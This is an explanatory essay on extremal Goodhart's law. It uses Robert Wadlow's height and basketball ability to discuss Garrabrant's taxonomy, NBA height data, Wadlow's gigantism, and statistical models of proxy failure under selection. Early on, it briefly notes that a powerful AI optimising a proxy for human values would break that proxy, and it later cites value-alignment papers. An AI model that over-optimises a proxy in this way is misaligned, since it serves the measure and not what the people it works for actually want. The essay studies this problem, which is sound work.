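# The tallest man and basketball: an example of extremal Goodhart

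## Where the example comes from and what it says

Taller people tend to be better at basketball, but the tallest person on record, Robert Wadlow, who stood 8 ft 11 in (2.72 m), would have struggled to play because he needed leg braces to walk. This example illustrates *extremal Goodhart*, one of several ways a useful measurement can stop being useful when someone optimizes for it strongly enough. The example comes from Scott Garrabrant's *Goodhart Taxonomy*, published on 30 December 2017 on LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning and artificial intelligence.

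The *goal*, V, is what one actually wants, which in this example is basketball ability. Ability is hard to judge in a stranger, so a scout may instead use height as a *proxy*, U, something measurable that tends to rise and fall with the goal. *Optimisation pressure* is how hard the scout selects or pushes for high values of the proxy. Preferring candidates over six feet is light pressure, while searching all of recorded history for the tallest person is about as heavy as the pressure can get.

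Goodhart's law is named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who wrote that a pattern found in statistics "will tend to collapse" once people put pressure on it in order to control something. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018), which grew out of the LessWrong post, points out that later writers have read the law much more broadly. The paper uses the name for any case in which people optimise a once-helpful metric until further optimisation does nothing or does harm. LessWrong's own entry on *Goodhart's Law* tells a story about a Soviet factory that was graded on the number of shoes it made, a fair proxy for productivity, and was soon making large numbers of tiny, useless shoes. The forum has a practical interest in the law because it predicts that a decent proxy for what people care about will break if someone sets a powerful AI to optimise it.

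### Four ways for height to mislead

Garrabrant starts from the idea that Goodhart's law covers at least four mechanisms, which need different remedies. The post gives a basketball example of each.

Garrabrant considers *regressional Goodhart* the most benign of the four effects and also the hardest to avoid, since it occurs whenever the proxy and the goal are not exactly the same. Selecting on an imperfect proxy also selects for its error. In symbols, U = V + X, where X is noise. A candidate with a very high U probably has both a high V and a high X, so V will predictably be lower than U. Height is not an estimate of ability in the same units, so Garrabrant restates the point in percentiles for cases like this one. A typical member of the tallest 1 per cent, for example, will be a worse player than a typical member of the most able 1 per cent. In the basketball example, the best player is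 only 6 ft 3 in (1.91 m), and a random 7 ft (2.13 m) person in their twenties would probably not be as good. Height still helps, though, so a scout with nothing else to go on should take the tallest candidate.

In *causal Goodhart*, someone intervenes to raise the proxy, but the goal does not improve because the proxy never caused it. In the post's example, a person who wants to be taller notices that height goes with basketball skill and starts practising basketball. The roles are swapped here, with height as the goal and skill as the proxy. Height contributes to skill, but practice raises skill without affecting height. Garrabrant distinguishes this mechanism from the others by noting that it disappears when one chooses among existing cases instead of changing them. Choosing someone from among good basketball players is a sensible way to find a tall person, even though practising basketball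 does not make anyone taller.

*Adversarial Goodhart* involves a second agent with a different goal, W, that competes with V for the same resources. If the agent learns that U decides the outcome, it has an incentive to make high values of U coincide with high values of W, and doing so weakens the link between U and V. For example, aspiring players for the NBA, the top North American professional league, might lie about their height. Garrabrant considers adversarial Goodhart the main mechanism behind Goodhart's original law.

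Wadlow is an example of *extremal Goodhart*, in which the relation between proxy and goal at extreme values of the proxy differs from the one observed in the ordinary range. Nobody cheats or tries to make Wadlow taller, which rules out the adversarial and causal mechanisms. Under regressional Goodhart alone, the tallest candidate would disappoint but still be the best choice, whereas a scout would do better with almost anyone who is merely tall than with Wadlow.

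### Why the extreme is different

Garrabrant's general argument for expecting such failures has two parts. One is the maxim that patterns "tend to break at simple joints." A joint is, roughly, a place where a simple description separates one group of situations from the rest, and "the proxy is very large" is a very simple description. So a correlation that holds among naturally occurring heights may not hold at the far end of the scale. The maxim is a rule of thumb, and Garrabrant offers no proof of it.

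The other part concerns rarity and is better supported. So few people are close to nine feet tall that they could all be terrible at basketball and the correlation between height and ability across the whole population would barely change. A strong correlation is therefore weak evidence about the extreme, however many people of ordinary height it includes. An optimiser searches for exactly these extreme cases, which contributed least to the evidence. Garrabrant also gives a small mathematical model of the effect, using a normal distribution with its tails cut off.

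The post's everyday example of extremal Goodhart is the human taste for sugar. Humans evolved to like sugar in an environment where it was scarce and eating it was correlated with nutrition and survival. Once they became good at getting sugar, they ate far too much of it and their health declined.

One reader objected to this in the comments, arguing that sugar was rarer than vitamins in the ancestral environment, so a taste for it was a way of pursuing calories, which meant survival. Ancestors with access to packaged cakes such as Twinkies would have been better off eating them. On this view, nothing has corrupted the signal. The reader saw people's open-ended preference for something that eventually becomes harmful as a mistake about the world, distinct from a proxy that someone has learned to hack. The reader preferred the example of bright colours in fruit, which once indicated vitamins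 but which breeders can now produce at will. The reader would also accept artificial sweeteners, which break the link between sweetness and calories, but did not count mere extrapolation beyond the range of one's data as Goodhart's law.

Garrabrant replied that the Twinkies were the reason the example worked. People "learned" that sugar was good when there was never much of it, then became better at optimising for it, and the proxy stopped working once there was a lot. Garrabrant agreed that not every mismatch between past experience and present circumstances counts as Goodhart's law. It does when the mismatch arises because somebody's optimisation has made the proxy large, since the optimisation has then caused the failure.

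This seems a good test, and sugar passes it, but Wadlow's height alone does not, because it came from a pituitary disorder and nobody was optimising for anything. His example becomes a full case of Goodhart's law only if we add a scout with orders to sign the tallest person on record, which the post leaves the reader to do.

### Who wrote it

The basketball examples are all in the "Quick Reference" near the top of the post, a section Garrabrant added after publication. The Wadlow example began as a comment by the LessWrong user Unnamed, who offered basketball examples of regressional and extremal Goodhart. Someone replied that it would be nice to have one for all four types. Unnamed then suggested a college player who grows his hair upwards before the draft so that NBA teams will measure him to the top of it. Another commenter quoted a 2003 newspaper story about a real case, in which a Stanford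 player named Collins told the university's sports information officer in his junior year that he wanted to be 7 feet tall, and was listed at 7 feet from then on. For the causal type, Noah Walton imagined a college team in the early 1900s whose players all wear high heels because being tall makes people better at basketball, and who end up slower and with more foot injuries.

Another reader, who had found the post hard to hold in mind at once, then cut it down to a short outline with one basketball example for each type and posted that as a comment. Garrabrant added the outline to the post as the Quick Reference, but replaced the causal example with a person who practises basketball in order to grow. This is less vivid than Walton's heels but fits the definition better. Height does help in basketball, as stated in the Quick Reference under the regressional type, so a team in heels has found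 a bad way of adding height rather than relied on a correlation without a cause behind it.

All this happened within three months. On 27 March 2018 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on AI alignment, announced the paper with Manheim in *New paper* (2018), which repeats the four cases in the wording of the Quick Reference. Unnamed's handle appears in neither text, so a reader who finds the Wadlow example there will naturally credit Garrabrant. When a commenter asked for examples that people face more often, Garrabrant agreed that his were not common at all and said that the theory was the main product.

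The cases changed somewhat on the way from the comments to the post:

| Type | As first suggested in the comments | In the Quick Reference |
|---|---|---|
| Regressional | The best player, going by the NBA's most valuable player award, is 6 ft 3 in; a random 7-footer would be "pretty good" but below NBA standard | The best player is only 6 ft 3 in; a random 7-footer would probably not be as good |
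| Causal | A college team wears high heels | Someone practises basketball to grow taller |
| Extremal | Wadlow's height, disorder and leg braces, his death at 22, his place relative to the regression line, and the limits of the human body | Wadlow's height, disorder and leg braces |
| Adversarial | A player grows his hair upwards before teams measure him | Aspiring players lie about their height |

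Most of the changes tighten the wording, but the extremal case also lost three remarks. It kept its central phrase, that Wadlow "required leg braces to walk and had little feeling in his legs and feet", which Unnamed had already put in quotation marks.

Wadlow's death at 22 is the least important detail about him here. It shows how ill he was, but the argument about basketball doesn't depend on it.

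Unnamed's more important remark is that Wadlow's basketball ability was well below what one might naively predict from his height and the regression line, the straight line that best predicts ability from height. To be an example of extremal Goodhart, Wadlow has to fall far below that line. Regressional Goodhart already predicts that the tallest man won't be the best player, and a very tall man of good but unremarkable ability might sit right on the line. Unnamed had no measurement of Wadlow's ability and presumably inferred the shortfall from his braces and numb feet. The inference is safe, but readers of the Quick Reference have to make it themselves.

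Unnamed also wrote that the shortfall was unsurprising "because the human body wasn't designed for such an extreme height." The post omits this explanation, which leaves the pituitary disorder as the only cause it mentions. Unnamed's comment allows for both causes, but they have different implications. If the problem is the human frame, a healthy person of 8 ft 11 in would struggle as well, and extra height itself becomes harmful at some point. If the problem is the disorder, a healthy person of that height might play very well, and a scout who screened out the disease could keep picking the tallest candidate.

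## What the records show about height, basketball and Robert Wadlow

The Wadlow example depends on the claims that taller people tend to be better at basketball and that Wadlow's body would have kept him from playing well. Both are broadly right, but the records show that one of the post's supporting details is out of date and that Wadlow played some basketball as a boy before his legs failed.

### How much height helps

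*Larger Than Real Life*, a Sports Illustrated article (Torre, 2011), estimates that about 17 per cent of American men aged 20 to 40 who are 7 ft (2.13 m) or taller play in the NBA. For men between 6 ft 6 in and 6 ft 8 in (1.98 to 2.03 m), the figure is 0.07 per cent.

Nobody has a reliable count of American 7-footers. National health statistics show that 5 per cent of men are 6 ft 3 in or taller but include no figure for 7 ft, so Torre extended the curve to that height and estimated that there were fewer than 70 such men. Seventeen per cent of 70 is only about a dozen players, and if there were twice as many 7-footers, the percentage would halve. The estimate also depends on a curve drawn from ordinary heights still holding at the extreme. It could easily miss men whose height comes from a growth disorder, most of whom would lower the percentage.

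Eight years later Gardner (2019), in *The Air Up There Is Changing*, called the figure "probably not true." Listed heights mostly include shoes, so Gardner allowed an inch for them and counted only players listed at 7 ft 1 in or more. In about a decade, 51 Americans of that size had finished playing in Division I, the top level of college basketball, and four had made an NBA debut. That is about 8 per cent, and these men were already good enough to play for a major college. The sports site FanSided (2017) put the chance higher, at about 19 per cent, for American men of 6 ft 10 in or more. If extra height helps, a lower height cutoff should give a lower percentage, so this estimate also fits poorly with Torre's number.

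The correlation holds despite all this. Even if Torre's estimate were ten times too high, men over 7 ft would still be more than 20 times as likely to play in the NBA as men a few inches shorter.

A place in the NBA is an imperfect measure of ability, because teams themselves use height as a proxy when they decide whom to try. Ryan Blake, then the league's assistant director of scouting, told Torre that he would check up on "anyone over 7 feet that's breathing." This can work very well. Mark Eaton, who was 7 ft 4 in (2.24 m), had barely played in high school and was pursuing a career as a car mechanic when a junior-college coach spotted him in a tyre shop. The coach kept coming back until Eaton agreed to play, and Eaton was later named the NBA's Defensive Player of the Year twice. Chuck Nevitt, who was an inch taller, played only 826 minutes in nine NBA seasons and described his job as preparing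 the other players.

Some of the advantage may come from long arms rather than height. Most people's arm span roughly equals their height, but the average NBA player stands about 6 ft 7 in and has an arm span of 7 ft, according to Sports Illustrated's *The Case for Wingspan* (2012).

Among elite players, extra height seems to matter in some positions and not in others. *Body Height of Elite Basketball Players* (Zarić, Kukić and colleagues, 2020) compares the heights of players on teams that finished in the top 16 with those on teams that finished lower, one position at a time. It covers all 960 players at the 2010, 2014 and 2019 World Cups, using heights from the website of FIBA, the sport's international federation.

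| Position | Mean height, top 16 teams | Mean height, lower teams | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point guard | 189 cm | 186 cm | 2.92 cm |
| Shooting guard | 193 cm | 191 cm | 2.16 cm |
| Small forward | 202 cm | 200 cm | 2.49 cm |
| Power forward | 206 cm | 205 cm | 0.64 cm |
| Centre | 210 cm | 209 cm | 0.67 cm |

The first three differences are statistically significant and the last two are not. Power forwards and centres play nearest the basket and are the tallest men on the team. Zarić and colleagues suggest that every country picks the tallest centres it has, so their heights differ little between teams. They conclude that skill is the deciding factor among centres, but they did not measure skill, and a team's final ranking is a crude measure of how good its centre is. We would also expect this result in any group that coaches had already selected for height. It does not indicate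 that additional height makes a centre worse. The tallest player in the sample was 222 cm, half a metre shorter than Wadlow, so the study provides no evidence about heights like his.

### Whether the best player is still 6 ft 3 in

The best player in Garrabrant's regressional example is only 6 ft 3 in. Garrabrant does not name him, but he could be Stephen Curry of the Golden State Warriors, who won the Most Valuable Player award in 2014–15 and 2015–16 (Field Level Media, *Thunder star Shai Gilgeous-Alexander repeats as NBA MVP*, 2026).

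The detail is now out of date. The winners from 2019 to 2026 were Giannis Antetokounmpo, Nikola Jokić, Joel Embiid and Shai Gilgeous-Alexander, according to Arizona Sports (2026). The NBA lists Gilgeous-Alexander at 6 ft 6 in and the other three at 6 ft 11 in or 7 ft.

The best player may now be the tallest one. Victor Wembanyama of the San Antonio Spurs is 7 ft 4 in. In 2025–26 he received all 100 first-place votes for Defensive Player of the Year, becoming the award's first unanimous winner and, at 22, its youngest, according to CBS Sports' *Victor Wembanyama unanimously named NBA Defensive Player of the Year* (2026). He came third in the vote for Most Valuable Player (MVP) (TSN, *The NBA’s Wembanyama era is clearly underway*, 2026). By the end of November 2026, The Ringer's *NBA First-Quarter Awards* (2026) rated him the favorite for the next MVP award. Kram (2026), in *Wembanyama’s case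 as the NBA’s greatest defensive player ever*, found a reasonable argument that nobody in the league's history had defended better.

Wembanyama's height helps him because he is closer to the basket, which hangs 10 ft (3.05 m) up, and few opponents can block his shots. However, Amy Pope, a physicist at Clemson University, told Scientific American for *San Antonio Spurs star ‘Wemby’ is rocking the NBA playoffs* (2026) that long arms make the shooting motion harder for many tall players to coordinate. Wembanyama does not have this trouble, and he releases the ball from so high that he needs only a small jump.

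Garrabrant's regressional point still holds, because a random 7-footer would be far worse than the best player in the world. But if ability does start to fall beyond some height, Wembanyama is a good reason to put that height above 7 ft 4 in, at least for someone healthy. A reader of the post might otherwise suppose that the advantage of height ends somewhere around 6 ft 5 in.

### Players taller than Wembanyama

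The two tallest men to play in the NBA, Gheorghe Muresan and Manute Bol, were both 7 ft 7 in (2.31 m). The Ringer's *The Tall Tales of Six Men Too Big for Basketball* (2018) describes six other men, about that tall or taller, who had not reached the league. Most of their records are poor. Paul Sturgess, at 7 ft 8 in (2.34 m), scored 11 points and blocked no shots in 13 games in the NBA's development league. Bob Wegner, who was as tall as Sturgess, needed five operations by the age of 21 and scored seven points in 15 games for a small college. Sun Mingming, who was taller than both, had a good shooting touch, but a tumour on his pituitary gland had left him weak and quick to tire. He scored 28 points in 23 games for one minor-league team.

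Kenny George did much better. In 2007–08 he made 69.6 per cent of his shots, the best rate in American college basketball, and his team was the strongest in its conference. But he could play only about 20 minutes a game, and he then lost part of his right foot to an infection that ended his college career. According to the article, George would have made the NBA had he stayed healthy.

The Ringer picked these men because they had fallen short, so their stories cannot show how often men of this size fail, but they do hint at why. George played superbly but could not stay on the court. Gardner reports something similar of Boban Marjanović, a 7 ft 3 in centre who in 2019 ranked as the fourth most efficient player in NBA history among those with at least 1,000 minutes, yet usually played only a few minutes at a time. For some very tall players, height still seems to be an advantage while they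 are playing, but stamina and mobility limit how long they can play.

### Wadlow's legs, and his basketball

Wadlow had *pituitary gigantism*, extreme growth that occurs when the pituitary gland produces too much growth hormone before the growth plates in the bones close. The review *Neuropathic foot ulcers in the tallest patients with acromegalic gigantism* (de Herder and Raymond, 2023) describes his medical history, based on his hospital records and a 1977 paper by the endocrinologist William Daughaday. His leg problems developed over about ten years.

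| Date | Age | Height | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1930 to 1931 | 11 to 13 | 208 to 221.5 cm | Doctors' report mentions no loss of feeling, ulcers or poor healing |
| October 1931 | 13 | Not given | Infection of the left foot after an injury |
| October 1932 | 14 | Not given | Infected toe and a broken bone in the left foot; leg reflexes "difficult to obtain" |
| March 1935 | 17 | 244 cm | Ulcer on the right big toe; reduced sense of vibration, temperature and pain in the feet and lower legs; no reflexes |
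| October 1936 | 18 | 255.9 cm | Knock knees and deformed feet, visible in a photograph |
| Last years | Up to 22 | Up to 272 cm | One or two canes; a leg brace |
| July 1940 | 22 | 272 cm | Death from an infected abrasion |

The first row is weaker evidence than the later ones because the doctors may not have checked for symptoms that the report leaves out. The decline is clear from October 1932 onwards. Wadlow eventually needed the brace because a paralysed nerve had left him with drop foot, an inability to lift the front of the foot properly. The brace rubbed his ankle, the abrasion became infected, and the infection spread to his blood before penicillin was readily available. Daughaday also suspected that a trapped nerve in the wrist made it hard for Wadlow to hold a pen, which would also have made it harder to handle a ball.

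So the Quick Reference describes Wadlow's last years correctly, but he did play basketball as a boy. According to KBIA's *Remembering Alton's beloved Robert Wadlow, tallest man ever* (2018), a public radio feature for the centenary of his birth, he was the "dropper", who stood by the basket and waited for team-mates to pass him the ball. According to the history blog Digging History, he also wanted to play in high school, but the coaches were afraid he would hurt himself, and the season was over by the time he had shoes that fitted. Neither account cites a biography or a newspaper of the period, so these details are best treated as local stories.

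The dropper story is believable. Sturgess can hold the rim without jumping at 7 ft 8 in, and Wadlow passed that height in his teens. The job needed reach and almost no running, so it would have suited a boy with bad feet. He may even have been valuable in a school game, but he would have been much less useful against professionals, who can keep the ball away from a man who cannot follow them. Neither account includes a record of a game that would show how well he did the job.

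### Height or disease

The growth hormone, his sheer size, or the two together could have ruined Wadlow's legs. Other men offer a partial comparison.

De Herder and Raymond describe six famous men with pituitary gigantism, including Wadlow. Three of them were no taller than many NBA centres. John Aasen, a film actor, was 218.4 cm (7 ft 2 in) and was hospitalised at 46 after four years of recurring ulcers on both feet. Jóhann Petursson, at 220.5 cm, had ulcers by the age of 20 and had lost feeling in his legs. Max Palmer, at 224.8 cm, was hospitalised with an infected toe at 24. One of the taller men, Cecil Boling, reached 235 cm. He needed leg braces by 21 and a wheelchair by 28, and later lost both legs below the knee.

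Kareem Abdul-Jabbar is the same height as Aasen and played 1,560 NBA games. Wembanyama is within about a centimetre of Palmer in height. Shawn Bradley, at 7 ft 6 in (2.29 m), is taller than Aasen, Petursson and Palmer, and he played for three NBA teams after going second in the 1993 draft. *Larger Than Real Life* does not include Bradley among the several NBA players it names as having gigantism. A man can therefore be 7 ft 6 in tall and have legs fit for professional basketball, while a shorter man with gigantism may have lifelong foot trouble.

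This comparison cannot show how common either outcome is, because De Herder and Raymond chose their six patients for having foot ulcers and NBA teams choose men who can play. Teams also screen very tall recruits for gigantism, so a rough form of the healthy scouting policy imagined for Wadlow's case already exists. Gigantism does not always prevent a basketball career. Muresan, at 7 ft 7 in, and Pavel Podkolzin, a first-round draft pick at 7 ft 5 in, both had it and played in the NBA.

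Great height does some harm even without a pituitary disorder. Rik Smits, a 7 ft 4 in centre, wore such tight shoes as a teenager that he damaged the nerves in his feet, and he needed four operations to repair them. Of the 15 retired 7-footers whom Torre interviewed, 11 had suffered a major knee, foot or back problem. Great height may also shorten lives. Lemez, Wattie and Baker (2017), in *Do "big guys" really die younger?*, studied 3,901 American professional players and found a death rate about 30 per cent higher in the taller half than in the shorter half, after allowing for the decade of birth. A higher death rate doesn't mean that taller men play worse, and three of the five men with the most NBA games as of 2011 were 7-footers.

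In acromegaly, the body makes too much growth hormone after the growth plates have closed, so the patient does not grow taller. Nerve trouble in the hands is common among these patients, but numb legs and missing reflexes are very rare, and doctors have reported them more often in people with gigantism. This suggests that the hormone damages the legs most when the patient is also very large. De Herder and Raymond list deformed legs, weak muscles and poor footwear as possible contributors, and point out that great weight on misshapen feet concentrates pressure in a few places. But gigantism also starts earlier in life than acromegaly, and more years of excess hormone could explain some of the difference.

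We cannot separate these causes using Wadlow's own history, because his height, weight and years of illness all increased together. At 13 he was nearly as tall as Wembanyama is now, and his doctors had reported no loss of feeling. By 17 he had grown more than 20 cm and lost much of the feeling in his feet, but he had also had the disease for another three and a half years. We cannot compare him with healthy players at his final height either, because the tallest man in the sample of Lemez and colleagues was 231 cm, 41 cm shorter than Wadlow.

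## How a correlation can hold and then fail at the extreme

Because height and basketball ability are imperfectly correlated, the tallest man will usually not be the best player. This explains part of what happened with Wadlow, and a simple model shows how much.

### When the tallest man is still the best bet

Suppose we measure height (U) and ability (V) in standard deviations from the average, and the two follow a joint normal distribution, a two-dimensional bell curve, with correlation ρ. Then

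V = ρU + √(1 − ρ²) × Z

where Z is a standard normal variable that stands for everything in ability unrelated to height. Z averages zero at every height, so a man of height U has an expected ability of ρU. If ρ is 0.8, that is 1.6 at U = 2 and 3.2 at U = 4. The shortfall grows with height, which is regressional Goodhart, but expected ability never stops rising, so the tallest candidate remains the best bet.

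This model fails badly for Wadlow. He was more than ten standard deviations taller than the average American man, so even with a correlation of 0.4, the model would predict that his basketball ability was more than four standard deviations above average, a level that only about one man in 30,000 reaches.

*Why the tails come apart* (Lewis, 2014) explains why the tallest man is rarely the best player even where the model holds. The points on a scatter plot of two correlated variables roughly fill a tilted ellipse. An ellipse has no sharp corner, so its rightmost point (the tallest man) lies below its highest point (the best player). A commenter on the post pointed out that the true regression line passes through that rightmost point, so the picture agrees with the formula.

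The ellipse bulges because there are many more people at slightly lower heights. Lewis's toy model has two independent traits that matter equally, and we can take them to be height and coordination. If ten men are at +4 in height, about 500 are at +3. Probably none of the ten is also at +2 in coordination, but about a dozen of the 500 are, and each of them beats a man at +4 with average coordination. A random man at +4 is still better on average than a random man at +3, which is why Lewis would bet on a player of 6 ft 11 in over one of 6 ft 4 in. (Lewis's geometric version of the argument says "R-square" where it needs the correlation itself. A correlation of 0.5 turns +4 into an expected +2, but it accounts for a quarter of the variance, not half.)

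*Why the tails come apart* also discusses a rival explanation, that beyond some height a player loses more from reduced agility than he gains from being taller. Lewis guesses that such hidden trade-offs are common, but doubts that there is one behind every pair of variables whose extremes diverge. In Garrabrant's later terms, Lewis was distinguishing extremal from regressional Goodhart.

The LessWrong post *Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”* (2019) argues that the regressional type isn't Goodhart's law. In the law's usual wordings, a measure stops being good once it becomes a target, or a regularity collapses under pressure. Neither wording fits the regressional case, where height was already an imperfect guide to basketball ability and gets no worse among the very tall. The post would reserve the name for failures beyond the unavoidable error of an imperfect correlation.

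Manheim replied mostly with a reading list, which began with the 2018 paper and ended with newer posts on the difference between the regressional and extremal types. Manheim and Garrabrant concede in a footnote to the paper that their categories do not match what Goodhart and others originally discussed, which gives the objection some support.

Whether height remains a "good measure" under selection depends on what it is used for. In the model with ρ = 0.8, the correlation between height and ability falls to 0.38 among the tallest 1 per cent of men and 0.24 among the tallest one in a million, so height becomes a poor way to rank the men who remain. Choosing the tallest of them is still right in this model, but it no longer is in cases of extremal Goodhart.

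### A boundary on what is possible

Garrabrant's mathematical example is the same bell curve with every point outside a large circle removed, so U² + V² < r². Garrabrant gives no numbers, so this section uses ρ = 0.8 and r = 4.

At a given height U, the circle leaves only abilities between −b and b, where b = √(r² − U²). Without the circle, V would have a mean of ρU and a standard deviation of s = √(1 − ρ²) = 0.6. Removing the abilities above b lowers the mean to

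expected V = ρU − s × φ(t) / Φ(t), where t = (b − ρU) / s

Here φ(t) is the height of the standard normal curve at t, and Φ(t) is the share of the area under the curve to the left of t. The lower limit, −b, is too far from the mean to matter.

At U = 3, b is √7, or 2.65, and ρU is 2.4, so t is 0.41. The ratio φ/Φ is 0.56, and expected V is 2.4 − 0.6 × 0.56, or about 2.1. At U = 3.9, b is 0.89 and ρU is 3.12, so t is −3.72. The ratio rises to 3.96, and expected V falls to 3.12 − 0.6 × 3.96, or about 0.75.

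| Height (U) | Highest possible V | Expected V without the circle | Expected V with the circle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3.46 | 1.60 | 1.60 |
| 3 | 2.65 | 2.40 | 2.07 |
| 3.5 | 1.94 | 2.80 | 1.67 |
| 3.9 | 0.89 | 3.12 | 0.75 |

At U = 2, the boundary is so far above the typical ability that it makes no difference. Expected V peaks at about 2.1 near U = 2.9 and then declines. At U = 3.9, the circle limits V to at most 0.89 whatever ρ is, and the correlation would lead us to expect abilities above that limit.

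Someone who draws a thousand points and keeps the one with the highest U will usually get a point near the peak. With two billion draws, the point kept will be near U = 3.9, and drawing only ten would have given a better result. This failure is hard to detect from the correlation, because the circle removes only about three points in every thousand and lowers the correlation from 0.80 to about 0.79.

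A reader asked Garrabrant whether extremal Goodhart was just a special case of regressional Goodhart where the ellipse is a circle. Garrabrant said it was not, although the two cannot be fully separated because the regressional effect is always present. With the boundary, weak optimisation finds a high V and very strong optimisation finds a low one, whereas without it strong optimisation only fails to find the best point.

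The circle illustrates the mechanism but is a poor model of basketball. It is symmetrical, so it would also make the very best players about average in height. A more realistic boundary would rule out only the combination of enormous height and quickness.

### A bent curve or a different process

Manheim and Garrabrant divide extremal Goodhart into two forms. In *model insufficiency*, someone has learned a simplified relation that is roughly right in the observed range, and selection leads to cases where the simplification matters. In the letters used here, their formula is

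U = V(s) + V′(s)

where s is the state of the world, such as a particular candidate. They do not define V′, but it evidently stands for the error of the simplified relation. Unlike random noise, this error depends on the case. For example, someone might fit a straight line because the curved terms are tiny in the observed range, and then select cases where those terms are large.

In a *change in regime*, the learned relation may be exactly right in the observed range, but a different one holds beyond some value a:

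V = U + x where U ≤ a

V = U + y where U > a

One of the paper's examples is a wind gauge that reads too low once the wind exceeds its limit. Another is the relation between altitude and wind speed, which changes above the lowest layer of the atmosphere. If x and y are constants, a higher proxy still helps on either side of the threshold a, and the harm comes from a single drop of x − y when the proxy crosses a.

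Wadlow's growth disorder suggests a change in regime. Most tall men are tall because of ordinary inheritance and nutrition, but he was tall because of excess growth hormone, so a relation learned from them need not hold for him. The mechanical load on a larger body suggests model insufficiency instead. A man scaled up in proportion from 176 cm to 272 cm would weigh about 3.7 times as much, but the cross-section of his bones would be only 2.4 times as large, so each square centimetre of bone would carry about 55 per cent more weight. This load increases smoothly with height, so a straight line fitted to ordinary men would miss a bend in the relation at greater heights.

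The change in regime seems the better description of Wadlow, because men with his disorder have had ruined feet at heights where healthy men play professionally. But it does not fit the formula neatly, since no single height a separates the healthy from the sick. The share of men with a growth disorder rises with height, so the relationship between height and average ability could change gradually even if each man clearly belonged to one group or the other. A scout would need medical records, as well as heights and results, to distinguish this from the effect of load. At 8 ft 11 in, load would probably have been a serious problem for a healthy man too.

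Manheim and Garrabrant do not fully separate the two forms either. Their main example of model insufficiency is a curve mistaken for a simpler one, but elsewhere in the paper they count a nonlinear effect of an ignored cause as a regime change.

Another commenter on Garrabrant's post thought the extremal examples were really about nonlinearity, because people see a correlation only near current values, where any smooth curve looks straight. The commenter wrote that a man of 270 cm obviously has an unusual body, but that it is harder to say what happens at 215 cm, when the NBA average is 198 cm. The commenter made up ability ratings of 0.8, 1.0, 1.2 and 1.5 for players of 170, 180, 190 and 200 cm. The last increase is the largest, but so few people are taller than 200 cm that nobody could tell from these ratings whether ability was still rising at 220 cm.

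This is a fair criticism of the example. No scout would sign a man in leg braces, but one might easily overrate a healthy-looking 7-footer. The question now has an answer for at least one man, since Wembanyama is among the best players in the world at 224 cm. However, "nonlinear" describes only the shape of the failure. The circle, the disease and the load on the bones can all make expected ability fall with height, and a scout would guard against each differently.

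A scout who picks Wadlow selects for height without changing it, so the failure is not causal Goodhart. It could be causal if a doctor gave a healthy boy growth hormone to make him a better player. The scout and the doctor would both be overlooking that the hormone affects the legs as well as height. Manheim and Garrabrant say more generally that a misunderstanding of causes that produces causal Goodhart under intervention can produce extremal Goodhart under selection.

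### When the error has a heavy tail

Strong selection can also do harm when the relation between proxy and goal is the same everywhere. The cause in this case is *heavy-tailed* error, meaning that very large errors are rare but far more common than under a normal distribution.

In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) study the model U = V + X, where the error X is independent of V. They distinguish a *weak* Goodhart's law, in which optimising the proxy too far is useless for the goal, from a *strong* one, in which it is harmful. They prove that the distribution of X largely determines which one applies.

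Suppose V lies between 0 and 1 and a scout accepts only candidates with a proxy above 10. The best possible candidate then needs an error above 9, and the worst needs one above 10. The scout's method favours the better candidate only to the extent that errors above 10 are rarer than errors above 9.

| Distribution of the error | Chance of an error above 10, as a multiple of the chance of one above 9 | Expected V as selection tightens |
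|---|---|---|
| Normal, standard deviation 1 | 0.00007 | Approaches its maximum |
| Exponential, mean 1 | 0.37 | Stops improving (weak) |
| Power law, density proportional to x^−3.5 | 0.77 | Rises, then falls back to the average (strong) |

For the exponential error, the corresponding figure is 0.37 at every height, so beyond a certain point further selection changes nothing. If V is spread evenly between 0 and 1, its expected value stays at 0.58, only slightly better than the 0.50 of a random candidate.

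With the power law, the figure approaches 1 as the threshold rises, reaching 0.98 at a threshold of 100. Good and bad candidates are then almost equally likely to have an error large enough to pass. The correlation among accepted candidates also turns negative. When a power-law error has to exceed some minimum, the average excess is proportional to that minimum. The worst candidates need the largest errors to pass, so they exceed the threshold by more on average. With a threshold of 10, the worst accepted candidates have an average proxy of 16.7, compared with 16.0 for the best.

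Suppose a scout works from a list of recorded heights, and the clerk who typed it made a few errors, some of them enormous. The scout does well by taking everyone listed above 6 ft 6 in, but taking only the very top of the list yields ordinary men who had the worst typing errors in their heights. The harm comes from selecting too hard, without any change in regime, since the clerk is equally careless at every height and nobody on the list need be ill.

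El-Mhamdi and Hoang suggest that when errors follow a power law, selecting a smaller fraction than √(1/ρ² − 1), where ρ is the correlation, can be counterproductive. By this rule, a correlation of 0.99 would justify selecting no fewer than the top 14 per cent, and safely selecting the top 1 per cent would require a correlation of 0.99995. The rule is only a rough guide, because in their example where the goal also followed a power law, the harm began only at about the top one in four million, a far smaller fraction than the rule suggests.

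In the regressional baseline, where both the goal and the error are normal, the correlation among the top candidates goes to zero extremely slowly, while the expected value of the goal keeps rising.

Thomas and Kwa (2023), in *When is Goodhart catastrophic*, use the same model and show that expected V returns to its overall average for a wide class of heavy-tailed errors, provided that the error's tail is sufficiently heavier than the goal's. One reader objected that "catastrophic" was too strong a word for a return to the average, and the reply was that nothing worse can happen in the limit if the error is independent of the goal. So an independent error could at worst make the people with the highest proxy values ordinary players. To explain why Wadlow was much worse than ordinary in his last years, we need a link between the cause of his height and his loss of ability.

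Other readers of *When is Goodhart catastrophic* doubted that errors are ever independent of the goal in cases that matter. One comment gives an example in which dependence limits the gains from selection even without heavy tails. Let V be standard normal, and let the error be normal with a standard deviation of 2 when V is between −1 and 1, and zero otherwise. To reach a proxy of 8, a candidate with no error needs a V of 8, which almost never happens. A candidate with a V of 1 needs an error of 7, which is far more likely. As selection gets stronger, expected V therefore settles near 1 (the comment gives 0). If the error were independent of V, with a standard deviation of 2 throughout, expected V would grow without limit.

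Tighter selection can also drive expected V to minus infinity. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a case where this happens, in which the error averages zero and has the same variance at every value of V, but has a heavier tail where V is very low.

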